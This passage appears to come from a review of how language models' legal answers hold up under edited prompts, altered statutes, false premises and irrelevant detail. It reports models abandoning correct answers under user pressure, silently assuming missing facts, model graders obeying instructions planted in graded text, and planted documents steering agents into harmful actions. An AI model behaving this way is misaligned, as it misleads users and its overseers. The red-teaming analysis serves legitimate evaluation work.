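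Their paper also criticises the flip rate because it can count corrections and capitulations together. They could separate the two in arithmetic, where the answers are known. Under pressure, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

An average over all items can hide how much the effect depends on an item's difficulty. On moral questions, a user's opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten items where its own repeated answers had been fairly evenly divided. The overall figure was lower because the model found most items easy. If the same holds in law, a test made of textbook cases will understate the effect on disputed ones. But for the three models most affected by such opinions, about half of the total effect came from easy items, which they had always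 answered the same way.

### Rewording a question of interpretation

US judges often ask what a term in a statute or contract means to ordinary speakers, and a few have put the question to a language model. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of the question changes the answer. They gave 15 models nine versions of each of 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a satnav damaged in a minor car accident is a car "accessory". One version asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no", and another reversed this to "no or yes". Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose from lettered options. The models' answers were inconsistent across the versions, and slight changes in form could lead to very different conclusions.

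Random word choice explains little of this inconsistency, because the researchers measured the probability the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. Several versions of the question contain a negation, and "do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from trouble with negation or a bias towards one word, and has little to do with insurance. The models were GPT-4 and fourteen with open weights, so the result may not hold for today's strongest systems. It does show that a tester should ask a question in more than one form before attributing a changed answer to the law or the facts.

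Purushothama and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretation questions and also found considerable sensitivity to wording. Choi's test covers far more wordings than theirs, but far fewer disputes.

### Scoring a verdict, a list of statutes or a whole text

Hu and colleagues ask the model to choose one charge from four, listed in shuffled order, so scoring only requires comparing its letter with the correct one. A model that guesses gets about a quarter right both before and after the edit, which makes its drop ratio near zero. Any measure of robustness must therefore be reported with the original accuracy.

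Lists of statutes are harder to score than single verdicts. The statute score used by Chen and colleagues requires an exact match, so an answer that names two of three applicable articles scores the same as one that names none. Exact matching also makes a model look less reliable on lists than on single verdicts. If a model gets each of three articles right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right only 86% of the time. Reporting the share of applicable articles that the model named, and the share of named articles that apply, would distinguish partly correct lists from entirely wrong ones.

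Trivial differences can also count as errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models extract the parties to Polish procurement disputes. Exact matching penalised small variations in a company's name, so they compared only the number of parties on each side.

The same study shows how much a multiple-choice score can leave out. The team gave three models the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Bielik, a Polish model, answered 70%. In the written part, where candidates draft a judgment and need 50 points out of 100 to pass, the examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points and Bielik 8. Examiners can detect wrong provisions, misgrounding and one-sidedness only in answers long enough to contain them.

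The answer format may change which model looks more robust. Huang and Zhang asked for the second answer as free text, as yes or no, and as a choice between lettered options. When the user had stated an opposing opinion, the models ranked in much the same order across the three formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. When the user had only disputed the answer, the rankings agreed less, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.63.

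### Model graders and lawyers

Most teams can't ask lawyers to grade thousands of free-text answers, so many use another language model. Karp and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, giving it the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave the three draft judgments 88, 90 and 85 points, while the examiners gave them 37, 30 and 8. For the use of legal provisions, GPT-4o gave each draft 28 points out of 30, and the examiners gave each 0. A red team using a grader like this would miss most wrong provisions.

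That result came from one older grader and three texts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, GPT-5.4-mini did much better. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average scores of lawyers who graded blind, and its agreement with them on pass or fail had a kappa of 0.60. But when the benchmark tested whether the model could stand in for a human reviewer, using one expert's grades as the reference, it passed on solutions written by people and failed on solutions written by language models, which are what red teams grade.

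Model graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. Nearly all the disagreements were correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, often because they were not specific enough. If an edit only makes a model's answers shorter, such a grader could report flips that a lawyer would not.

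Human grading is itself an uncertain standard. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays to three examiners and 26 models. The examiners agreed closely except on one question, where some candidates reached the right result without naming the section of law that decided it. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of ten, and the third gave 1 or 2. The official grading rules do not settle which approach is correct. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores at or near the more generous ones, and none matched the third examiner's.

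This disagreement is about sound verdicts that rest on deficient reasoning, which may be exactly the failure a red team is looking for. A panel of model graders could agree almost perfectly and still pass such an answer. The remedy is to decide in advance whether it counts as a failure and write that into the marking scheme. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that writing a scheme for the particular task is the most effective way to bring model graders closer to human ones. The review also finds that nobody has properly tested how these graders treat a defensible solution that departs from the model answer.

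Model graders sometimes follow instructions embedded in the text they grade, so the grader should see only the answer and the marking scheme, not the manipulated prompt. The grader's verdicts also vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 changed 6.4% of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs of general, non-legal answers again. The control also covers this variation if the tester grades the rerun answers afresh.

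### Small sets of cases

Careful legal labels are expensive, so case sets are often small. In the constructed example, 35 flips among 140 correct answers give a rate of 25% (95% confidence interval about 19% to 33%). With 5 flips among 20 correct answers, the rate is still 25%, but the interval widens to 11% to 47%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of their questions and found 14 unstable, or 28% plus or minus 12 points.

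The 15 points attributed to the edit are also an estimate, with an interval of roughly 9 to 21 points if all the answers lost in the rerun were also lost after the edit, and roughly 6 to 24 if none were. The two totals are not enough to calculate this interval, so the tester has to keep the result of each case in each run.

If none of 20 correct answers flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 14%. Huang and Zhang apply this reasoning to a single question. After 21 identical answers, the model may still give the other answer up to 13% of the time.

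Running the same cases more times doesn't make up for having few cases. Suttle and Lillis have 24,000 answers from only 15 disputes, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The repetition gives a very precise measure of how the models treat those 15 disputes, but how well the results apply to other disputes depends on how typical the 15 are.

### What the testers are told to look for

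People or models that write attacks work from a brief, and its wording affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways their instructions differed, including length, examples and whether they defined harm. The researchers then adapted five real briefs to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran these against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. They changed only the brief and the target model.

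Briefs that named only a broad area of harm and briefs that named one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than briefs of intermediate specificity. Short and long briefs did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher for briefs with examples and lower for briefs that defined the harm. The same pattern appeared when a frontier model served as attacker and target.

The result on detail is firmer than the one on length, examples and definitions, because the researchers varied the level of detail deliberately. The other features came with the five original briefs, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were simulated, and the harms were physical, psychological and related to autonomy, so it is unknown how far the pattern holds for lawyers looking for bad legal answers.

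The finding on definitions is a problem for legal red teams, which can hardly do without them. A tester who hasn't been told that a right verdict under the wrong section of the law counts as a failure will probably overlook it. A lower success rate may be acceptable if it means everyone scores attacks in the same way. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the brief given to testers with the results. Readers can then see, for example, that a team found no one-sided advice because it asked its testers only for false citations.

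## Changing the law the model is shown: wrong provisions, false citations and outdated rules

A language model often gets the governing rule from a statute found by a search, a statute a client quotes from memory, or a judgment cited in the other side's letter. The tests in this group keep the facts the same but give the model a provision that does not apply, a falsified or outdated version of the right one, or an authority that does not exist.

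### The provision for a similar crime

Hu and colleagues took the facts of Chinese criminal cases from two public collections, LEVEN (3,323 questions) and CAIL2018 (15,806), and updated the charges to match current criminal law. Ten graduate law students compiled the lists of similar charges that supply the three wrong options in each question. In one case, a factory worker broke safety rules and a conveyor belt caught fire. The correct charge is negligently causing a serious accident, and arson is similar but wrong.

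The researchers tested GPT-3.5, two Chinese models (Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3), a version of Llama 3 adapted to Chinese, and Farui, a model specialised in law. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

The researchers edited the rule in two ways. In the first, they added a provision after the answer options, for either the correct charge or a wrong one, and presented it as related law that the model could consult. In the second, they rewrote the question to ask whether the defendant had committed a named wrong crime "or other crime". The table gives the accuracy on LEVEN, and the results on CAIL2018 were similar.

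| Model | No edit | Correct provision added | Wrong provision added | Wrong crime named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 65.3% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 83.4% | 65.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 79.8% | 62.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| Farui | 84.9% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 75.8% |

Hu and colleagues report a performance drop ratio of 30.6% for Llama 3, which corresponds to a fall of 20.8 percentage points. The falls may understate how many correct answers became wrong, because wrong answers that became correct can offset some of the losses.

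For four of the five models, naming a wrong crime did more harm than quoting its provision in full. This may be because a provision lists conditions that the model can compare with the facts, while a crime's name only suggests an answer.

The correct provision matched only one of the four options, so the models could have gained either by applying it to the facts or by picking the charge that went with the quoted text, whatever the facts. Following the text in this way would also explain the losses from the wrong provision. Llama 3 gained most from the correct provision and lost most from the wrong one, while Farui gained and lost least, as we would expect if the models differed mainly in how readily they followed the quoted text. A tester could separate the two explanations by quoting the provisions for all four charges, since the model would then have to choose between them on the facts.

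### Falsified versions of EU acts

The wrong provisions in that test were genuine, and a careful reader could reject them by checking their conditions against the facts. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) falsified the text of the law itself. They took 880 pairs of acts, dating from 1953 to 2025, from EUR-Lex, the official website for EU law. In each pair, one act affects the other in one of seven ways: it may repeal the other act expressly or by implication, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, or extend its validity or its application. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 1,127 questions about these effects, 161 for each type, each with four options and one correct answer.

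Apart from some tests of the answer format, the study compares three conditions. In knowledge recall (KR), the model receives only the question. In knowledge grounding (KG), it also receives the two authentic acts. In knowledge confidence (KC), it receives the question with altered versions of the acts.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the alterations. It received the question, the options and the correct answer, with instructions to lead a reader indirectly towards a wrong option without openly contradicting the correct one. It could change dates, periods of validity, the scope of a rule or exception, or which provision took precedence. It could also add tangential material that suggested a wrong reading.

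One question about two fishing regulations from 1983 asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December of that year, after the newer regulation had come into force. The correct answer is that the newer regulation governed saithe, while herring stayed under an earlier one. The altered version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserts a clause that applies the regulation to all fishing voyages completed after its publication, states that it replaces all temporary arrangements, and moves the provisions on herring to a less obvious place. These changes make a wrong option, under which the new regulation governs both fish, look well supported.

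The table shows the seven models' accuracy. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The last column comes from a parallel test with medical exam questions and altered medical texts.

| Model | EU law, no text (KR) | Authentic acts (KG) | Altered acts (KC) | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
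| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

With the altered acts, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the alterations did more than confuse them. A confused model would score near 25%, and a model that ignored the acts would score about as well as it did without them. GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4%, which means that the altered text steered it towards wrong options. It got wrong at least 79% of the questions it had answered correctly without the acts. That minimum assumes that every question it got right with the altered acts was one it had also got right without them.

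In a further experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers divided the acts into sections and varied the share they altered. Altering only some of the sections was enough to make the model less accurate than it was with no documents. Its accuracy was 53.9% with no documents, 35.7% with a fifth of the sections altered, and 14.8% with all of them altered.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to misleading text in law than in medicine. Their figures support this only for some models. The two GPT-OSS models still got more than half of the medical questions right, and Gemini did slightly better in medicine than in law. The other four models scored lower on the altered medical texts than on the altered acts.

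### The three context indices

Molfetta and colleagues summarise these accuracies in three indices, with KR, KG and KC written as fractions between 0 and 1.

Grounding Inefficiency Index: GII = 1 − (KG − KR) ÷ (1 − KR)

Parametric Override Index: POI = 1 − (KR − KC) ÷ (1 − KC)

Citation Sycophancy Index: CSI = 1 − (KG − KC) ÷ (1 − KC)

A low GII means that the model makes good use of authentic documents. The researchers interpret a low POI as a sign that altered documents easily displace the model's existing knowledge, and a low CSI as a sign that the model defers too much to altered documents. The CSI's name is confusing because a lower score on this sycophancy index is supposed to indicate more sycophancy. The test also has no user stating a view, so "deference to a document" would describe the behaviour better.

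Each formula simplifies to one error rate divided by another. GPT-OSS 120B answered 37.4% of questions incorrectly when given no documents, 7.5% when given authentic documents and 86.6% when given altered ones.

| Index | Simplified formula | GPT-OSS 120B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GII | (1 − KG) ÷ (1 − KR) | 7.5 ÷ 37.4 | 20.1% |
| POI | (1 − KR) ÷ (1 − KC) | 37.4 ÷ 86.6 | 43.2% |
| CSI | (1 − KG) ÷ (1 − KC) | 7.5 ÷ 86.6 | 8.7% |

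The CSI equals the GII multiplied by the POI, so it adds no information to the other two. More seriously, it falls whenever a model gets better at using authentic documents, even if altered documents affect it as much as before. If two models both score 13.4% with altered acts, but one scores 92.5% with authentic acts and the other 68%, their indices are 8.7% and 37%. The second model looks far more resistant only because it is worse at using authentic acts.

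This explains most of the paper's contrast between Llama-3.1 8B, with a CSI of 46.9%, and GPT-OSS 120B, with 8.7%. Llama's index is 5.4 times as high, and its error rate with authentic acts is 4.3 times as high. The error rates with altered acts differ much less, with GPT-OSS 120B's being 1.3 times Llama's. The POI has a similar defect, since it falls when a model's initial knowledge of the law is better. The plain accuracies are easier to interpret than any of the three indices.

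### Do larger models defer more?

Molfetta and colleagues report that larger models are more easily misled by altered law, and suggest that models trained to reason at length may rationalise a document instead of questioning it. Across the whole table, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini do score lowest on altered acts. But these models also differ from the others in developer and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

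Comparisons within a model family are fairer, and the table includes two. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.3 points lower than GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen-3 8B scored 2.6 points higher than Qwen-3 4B. With 1,127 questions, chance could produce a difference of about three points, so neither result is evidence that model size affects the score. On the altered medical texts, the larger model did better in both families.

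The claim about reasoning is also untested at higher reasoning effort, where it would matter most. The researchers ran the GPT-OSS models at low effort and limited Gemini to a comparable budget. More reasoning could help a model notice that two clauses in an altered act conflict, or help it build a better argument for the wrong answer. The researchers did not vary the effort, so they can't tell which of these happens.

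### Misled, or reading correctly?

The altered fishing regulation applies to all voyages and replaces all temporary arrangements. A lawyer who had only that text would probably also conclude that it covered herring. In the paired test's terms, the alteration is a material change to the law as stated, but the scoring keeps the old answer as if the change were immaterial. The model's answer is wrong about EU law in 1983, but it may be right if the question was what follows from the text provided.

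The prompt instructed models to use the texts when they were relevant and reliable, and to watch for details that might be incomplete or misleading. A model that had learned the real regulation was therefore free to discount the false one. But the prompt also instructed models to analyse closely how one act affected the other. The same prompt accompanied the authentic acts, so its warning did not indicate that a particular document was false.

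Models often had little to rely on except the text they were given. In another example, the alteration raises the amount at which the Commission must inform the Council from 2,800 million ECU (the EU's accounting unit before the euro) to 2,900 million, which nobody could detect from the text alone. The instructions for question writers even required questions that could not be answered without the source documents, so it is odd to penalise a model for relying on those documents. However, the models answered 44% to 71% of questions correctly without them, which suggests that they could answer many from memory or from clues in the options.

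A more informative test would start with questions that a model answers correctly every time without documents. If it then answers incorrectly after reading an altered act, the document has overridden the answer it would otherwise give. The tester could also ask separately what the supplied text provides and what the law is. Correct answers to both would show that the model can interpret the document and still detect that it misstates the law.

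This can still harm clients, because a legal product that retrieves a corrupted statute will give bad advice even if the model reads that statute accurately. The low scores show how much a product's answers depend on its documents being correct, but they are much weaker evidence that the models cannot reason about law.

### Repealed acts and overruled judgments

A model can be given the wrong law even when no one has forged anything. For example, a database may return last year's version of the deposit statute, or a judgment that a higher court has since overruled.

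Molfetta and colleagues argue that current models lack the temporal logic to determine whether a retrieved provision is still in force, and cite Llama-3.1's score of 62.1% on implicit repeals with authentic acts. In an implicit repeal, a later act replaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it, for example by setting new tax brackets. But Llama also scored 62.1% on express repeals, so implicit repeals were no harder for it. GPT-OSS 120B answered 92.5% of the questions on implicit repeals correctly, and Gemini 98.8%. They scored 95.7% and 95.3%, respectively, on acts that a later act had made obsolete.

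These two models could therefore work out which rule applied when they had both acts. The test doesn't show what they would do with only the old one, which is more likely to happen by accident. If a search returns only last year's deposit statute, the model has no later act to compare it with, so it would have to remember the amendment or warn the user that the text might be out of date.

In common-law countries, the same problem arises with precedent. *Do LLMs Truly “Understand” When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tested whether models could identify overruling relationships in 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. The models did worse on historical cases than on modern ones, and the study attributes many of their answers to shallow logical shortcuts. Lawyers most need this check for old judgments, which have had the most time to lose their authority.

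Even a current statute can mislead a model that isn't also shown the judgments interpreting it. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, a blog post about his own research, Kannan reports that showing a model a statute without the controlling case law can produce worse results than showing it nothing. This is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose the highest court has ruled that the tenant in the deposit case "moves out" when she returns the keys. A model shown only the statute may count the 30 days from the day the van left, whereas without the statute it might have applied the ruling from its training data.

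Searches do miss such cases. *Clerc* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for finding the US cases that a passage of legal analysis should cite. Search models that had not been trained on the task found only 48.3% of the relevant cases within their first 1,000 results. Search models may have improved since 2024, but a product that passes only the first ten results to its language model needs the relevant cases to appear in those ten.

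### Invented citations and false premises

Hou and colleagues also asked models to write legal analysis from the text of the cited cases and the preceding part of the document. GPT-4o's analyses had the highest word overlap with the original texts but contained the most hallucinations. A metric that rewards resemblance to real legal writing can therefore give the best score to the model that hallucinates most. This is an early result from one dataset, but it shows why a false citation is hard to notice, since the rest of the paragraph usually looks right.

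Invented authorities also reach models through court filings like those described earlier. The model receives the citation in a document filed under a party's name and may repeat it. If the model can also take actions, such as sending emails, an outsider can plant a document that induces it to do harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found this weakness in all the agents they tested.

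To handle a citation properly, the model has to check whether the authority exists, supports the point and is still good law. Misgrounding is harder to catch than an invented case because the cited authority exists. Molfetta and colleagues trace the term to *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues.

Even finding a citation in a document can be difficult for a language model. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on US court opinions published after July 2024, which the models could not have seen in training. In one task, the models had to say whether an opinion cited a particular authority. Of the 100 citations, half were real and half were fakes made by swapping two digits. In two smaller tasks, the models had to say whether the court had affirmed the lower court's decision and whether the text mentioned a particular author.

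Across all tasks, accuracy on the normal text ranged from 65.8% for a small Llama model to 86.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all five models scored near 50% without the text. Oddly, every model did better when the researchers shuffled the whole opinion, with scores of 80.6% to 96.1%. When they shuffled the text only locally, scores fell below those for the normal text. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, errors also increased with length about three times as fast in normal opinions as in shuffled ones.

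Srikumar and colleagues suggest that models read coherent text from one sentence to the next but only search it when it makes no sense, though they acknowledge that they can't establish this from the outside. The study is small and its models date from 2024. The published accuracies combine the tasks, so we can't tell how often a model accepted a fake citation. The results more firmly support the practical point that a standard test in which a model must find a phrase in unrelated text may overstate how well it will find one in a judgment. An ordinary text search can also find the phrase.

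A user can also introduce false law in the question itself, as the tenant does when she asks about "the 14-day deadline". The model should tell her that the deadline is 30 days and use that deadline in its answer. The leading question used by Hu and colleagues is milder, because it mentions a wrong crime without ruling out others.

To test a false premise fairly, the tester should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how long the landlord has. If the model answers 30 days there but calculates compensation from day 14 when the tenant asks, it has accepted a premise that it could have corrected. If it uses 14 days both times, it gets the law wrong even without the false premise, and the tenant's wording may have made no difference. Scoring only the answer to the tenant would count both cases as the same failure.

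The Stanford test of commercial research tools included questions with false premises, but the one-in-six error rate in The Decoder's headline covers all the questions, so it doesn't measure how often false premises caused errors. The tools have also changed since then, so the result is best read as evidence that retrieval alone had not solved the problem.

### When correct help leads to an error

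Adding correct law usually helps, but not on every question. In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues gave 17 models increasing amounts of help with 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam. The help came from law professors' explanations, which a language model had sorted into the facts, the issue, the rules, their application to the facts, and the conclusion. The researchers added these parts one at a time, and they gave only the name or number of the law before adding the text of the rules.

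The table shows accuracy for four of the models. Jurema is a small Qwen model with further training on Brazilian law.

| Model | No help | Facts and issue | Number of the law added | Text of the rules added | Application added | Conclusion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 95% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 73% | 74% | 74% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
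| Jurema-7B | 59% | 63% | 59% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 51% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 74% |

The text of the rules helped the models much more than the number of the law, which made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in tax law, where one question asks whom a municipality can pursue for property tax when the lease makes the tenant responsible for it. Across all the models, average accuracy in tax law was 60% without help, 64% with the number of the law, 78% with the text of the rules and 86% with their application.

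Accuracy generally rose with each step. Calais and colleagues describe the rise as consistent for all models, but Jurema and Qwen2.5-7B both lost two or three points when they received the conclusion. Matching a stated conclusion to one of four options requires hardly any law, so these drops are probably failures to follow the text.

Giving Jurema the number of the law caused a more specifically legal kind of error. In one question, a mechanic causes damage while working for a garage. Brazilian law makes the employer directly liable and lets it recover the money from the employee. After receiving the correct reference, Jurema wrote that the garage would be liable only if the mechanic's own assets were insufficient. The reference was genuine and relevant, but the model attached a false rule to it. The researchers sorted such errors into fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented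 rules, using categories from Damien Charlotin's database of court cases. Misrepresented rules were by far the most common.

Calais and colleagues measure how long a correct answer lasts by counting the steps from a model's first correct answer to its next wrong one, recording 0 if there is none. They treat lower values as more stable, but a model that loses the correct answer at the next step scores 1, which is lower than the 6 it would score if it kept the answer for five more steps before losing it. The average still gives an upper limit on how often a model lost a correct answer. Each question where this happened adds at least 1 to the total, so GPT-5.2's average of 0.112 at high effort means it happened on at most about 11% of its questions. Jurema's average of 1.05 is too high to give such a limit.

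They also propose "stable accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly at every step. For mid-sized models, this was up to 30 points below ordinary accuracy. Chance errors alone would produce some of that gap, because a model that is right 95% of the time will be right seven times in a row only about 70% of the time if its errors are independent. Exact matching penalises lists of statutes for the same reason.

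The researchers partly addressed this by asking each question three times with the options in different orders and taking the majority answer. Correct answers still turned wrong, and Jurema's average on the step count fell only from about 1.04 to 0.91. Majority voting reduces random errors but doesn't remove them, particularly on questions where the model is nearly undecided. A more direct control would be to ask each question seven times without help.

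## Changing how the facts are told: wording, irrelevant detail and personal attributes

The tests in this group keep the law the same and change how the facts are told. Some replace a single word, while others add long passages of irrelevant detail or change who the parties are. The effects range from almost nothing to a fall in accuracy of more than a third, but the edits with the largest effects are also the ones a lawyer would be least willing to call immaterial.

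### Synonyms, weather and the elements of another crime

Hu and colleagues edited the facts of the Chinese criminal cases from their test of wrong provisions, and again asked five models to choose the charge from four options. Chinese judges usually analyse a crime in four elements: who committed it, their state of mind, what they did, and the interest that the law protects. In some versions, the researchers replaced one random word with an everyday synonym. In others, they replaced the words that express the four elements with everyday synonyms or legal near-synonyms. They also tried adding a sentence about the weather, and adding the four elements of a similar crime at the end, taken either from the facts of cases about that crime or from the provision that defines it.

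The table gives the accuracy on LEVEN.

| Model | No edit | Everyday synonym | Legal near-synonyms | "It was a fine day" | Similar crime's elements, from case facts | Similar crime's elements, from the provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 78.2% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 68.1% | 53.4% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 73.8% | 68.1% | 73.5% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 59.6% |
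| Llama 3 | 67.9% | 68.8% | 61.3% | 69.2% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| Farui | 84.9% | 84.7% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 80.7% | 74.6% |

Using everyday synonyms or adding a sentence about fine or stormy weather made almost no difference to accuracy, though individual answers may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Adding a sentence about a dark night that was perfect for murder lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and the other models' by between 0.3 and 2.4. That sentence adds no fact about the defendant, but unlike the weather sentences, it hints at an intention.

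Legal near-synonyms lowered the models' accuracy by 4.6 to 6.6 points, or 5% to 10% of the original. Everyday synonyms for the words expressing the elements lowered it by less than 2%. The legal synonyms may have had a larger effect because terms with similar ordinary meanings often separate one offence from another. If the man in the bicycle case "seized" the bicycle, he may have used force, and if he "misappropriated" it, the owner may have entrusted it to him. Legal experts compiled the synonyms, but terms that are interchangeable in one case may not be in another.

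Adding the elements taken from a provision caused the largest losses, from 11% of the original accuracy for GPT-3.5 to 37% for Llama 3. Hu and colleagues treat this edit as immaterial because it keeps all the original facts. But the added text comes at the end of the facts. A tester might, for example, end the bicycle story with the elements of fraud: a person deceives an owner, intends to keep the property and obtains it. A reader could reasonably take this as a further description of the man, and fraud would then be a sensible answer.

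There is some evidence that the models read the additions this way. All five lost more points from these elements than from the full text of a wrong provision, which the researchers placed after the answer options and labelled as related law. Baichuan2 lost 24.3 points from the elements and only 4.9 from the provision. But the two edits also differ in length, wording and position. Elements taken from real case facts, which look more like new facts, also did less harm to every model than elements taken from the statute. The statutory version probably repeats the words that define the wrong charge, so it would mislead a model that matches words more than the case facts would.

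The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence of a reasoning failure. A tester could settle the question by giving the edited cases to lawyers who have not seen the originals. If the lawyers also choose the other charge, the edit is material. The same check would be useful for the near-synonyms.

### Stories that should not matter

People usually mention their hardship when they tell a lawyer about a dispute. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) suggests that such stories have little effect on models' decisions when the decision rule is clear. It tested eight models with emotional narratives that were irrelevant under the rule and found no meaningful shift in their decisions. In an extension to immigration cases, decisions moved by 0.8 percentage points on average, a statistically detectable shift that came mostly from one cluster of scenarios and models.

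Seven of the eight models also complied with a single added line that reversed the rule, which the study treats as evidence that they had not applied the rule simply because they hold to their original instructions. The models seem to resist irrelevant stories better than direct orders. This is more reassuring when a tenant honestly describes her troubles than when a document contains a planted instruction.

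Emotion can matter more when the decision involves discretion, and it can hurt the person who expresses it. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors in controversial US criminal cases, keeping the facts of each case fixed while varying the defendant's background and courtroom statement. Across 432,000 decisions, emotional statements could make the verdict harsher, apparently because the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. A jury may draw such conclusions from what a defendant says, so we cannot count every such change as a failure. The jurors' assigned political views also strongly affected severity, which is less surprising because the prompt told the models to hold them.

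The order of the parties and of their arguments also affected every model's decisions in the hard appeal cases used by Suttle and Lillis, although neither order has any legal significance.

### Questions made to look like a layperson's

Lou and Shin tested how benchmark scores change when questions no longer look as if a lawyer had prepared them. They drew 100 English four-option multiple-choice questions at random from LEXam and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They then distorted the questions with typing errors and irrelevant text.

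The typing errors were missing letters, swapped letters and presses of a neighbouring key, at a rate of one every two, three or four words. Accuracy generally fell, but more frequent errors did not always lower it further. GPT-4.1-nano sometimes began its response by mentioning a likely typo, even though the prompt had asked only for the answer.

Even the lightest version has far more errors than most people make, and some of them produce real words. In the paper's example, a question about a contract to value a house, "on demand" becomes "no demand" and "please select" becomes "lease select". A human reader would probably guess what the writer meant, but random misspelling can occasionally change the apparent facts or introduce an unrelated legal term. A tester should therefore check the distorted text before treating the edit as immaterial.

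As irrelevant text, Lou and Shin wrote sentences describing beautiful scenery, without numbers, instructions or legal terms. In one version, they put a block of 10 or 30 sentences before the question and another after it, and removed the line breaks to hide where the question began. In the other, they inserted two sentences between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer options. They report that performance declined overall and that the ranking of the models changed.

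They chose scenery as a best case, where the irrelevant detail is easier to separate from the relevant facts. A client's irrelevant details are usually about the dispute itself, such as the broken boiler in the deposit case, and are harder to separate. Removing the line breaks also makes the test harder, because the options are no longer on separate lines. If the undistorted questions kept their line breaks, part of the decline may come from this change in layout.

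The same edit sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's, although OpenAI developed all three. Lou and Shin do not identify a cause. The models differ in size and generation, so they may react differently, but chance is also a plausible explanation. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten points. If an edit has no systematic effect but ten answers change between correct and incorrect, they will split seven to three or wider about a third of the time, moving accuracy by at least four points up or down. Without repeated runs of the original questions, a small gain for one model and a small loss for another are not evidence of a real difference between them.

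Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. It covers only one developer's small models and two ways in which a lay account differs from a lawyer's. It usefully shows that someone can build such a test with few resources, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much worse a model's advice to a tenant will be than its advice to a lawyer.

An experiment described by Lou and Shin offers a more realistic source of questions. Laypeople and trained lawyers wrote claims for a mock online court from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written which, rated the lay claims lower overall, although some were better than expected. The lay writers reported relevant details less effectively and sometimes included them without a clear purpose. Giving models both versions of each claim would test the combined effect of all the differences between them,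 including those nobody has thought to simulate.

Some of those claims would lack a material fact and would need separate scoring. If the tenant never says when she moved out, the model should ask. Lou and Shin cite research on general tasks in which models assumed a value for the missing information, without saying so, 41.1% of the time. An answer based on an invented date may match the marking key by chance, but the tenant has no reason to rely on it.

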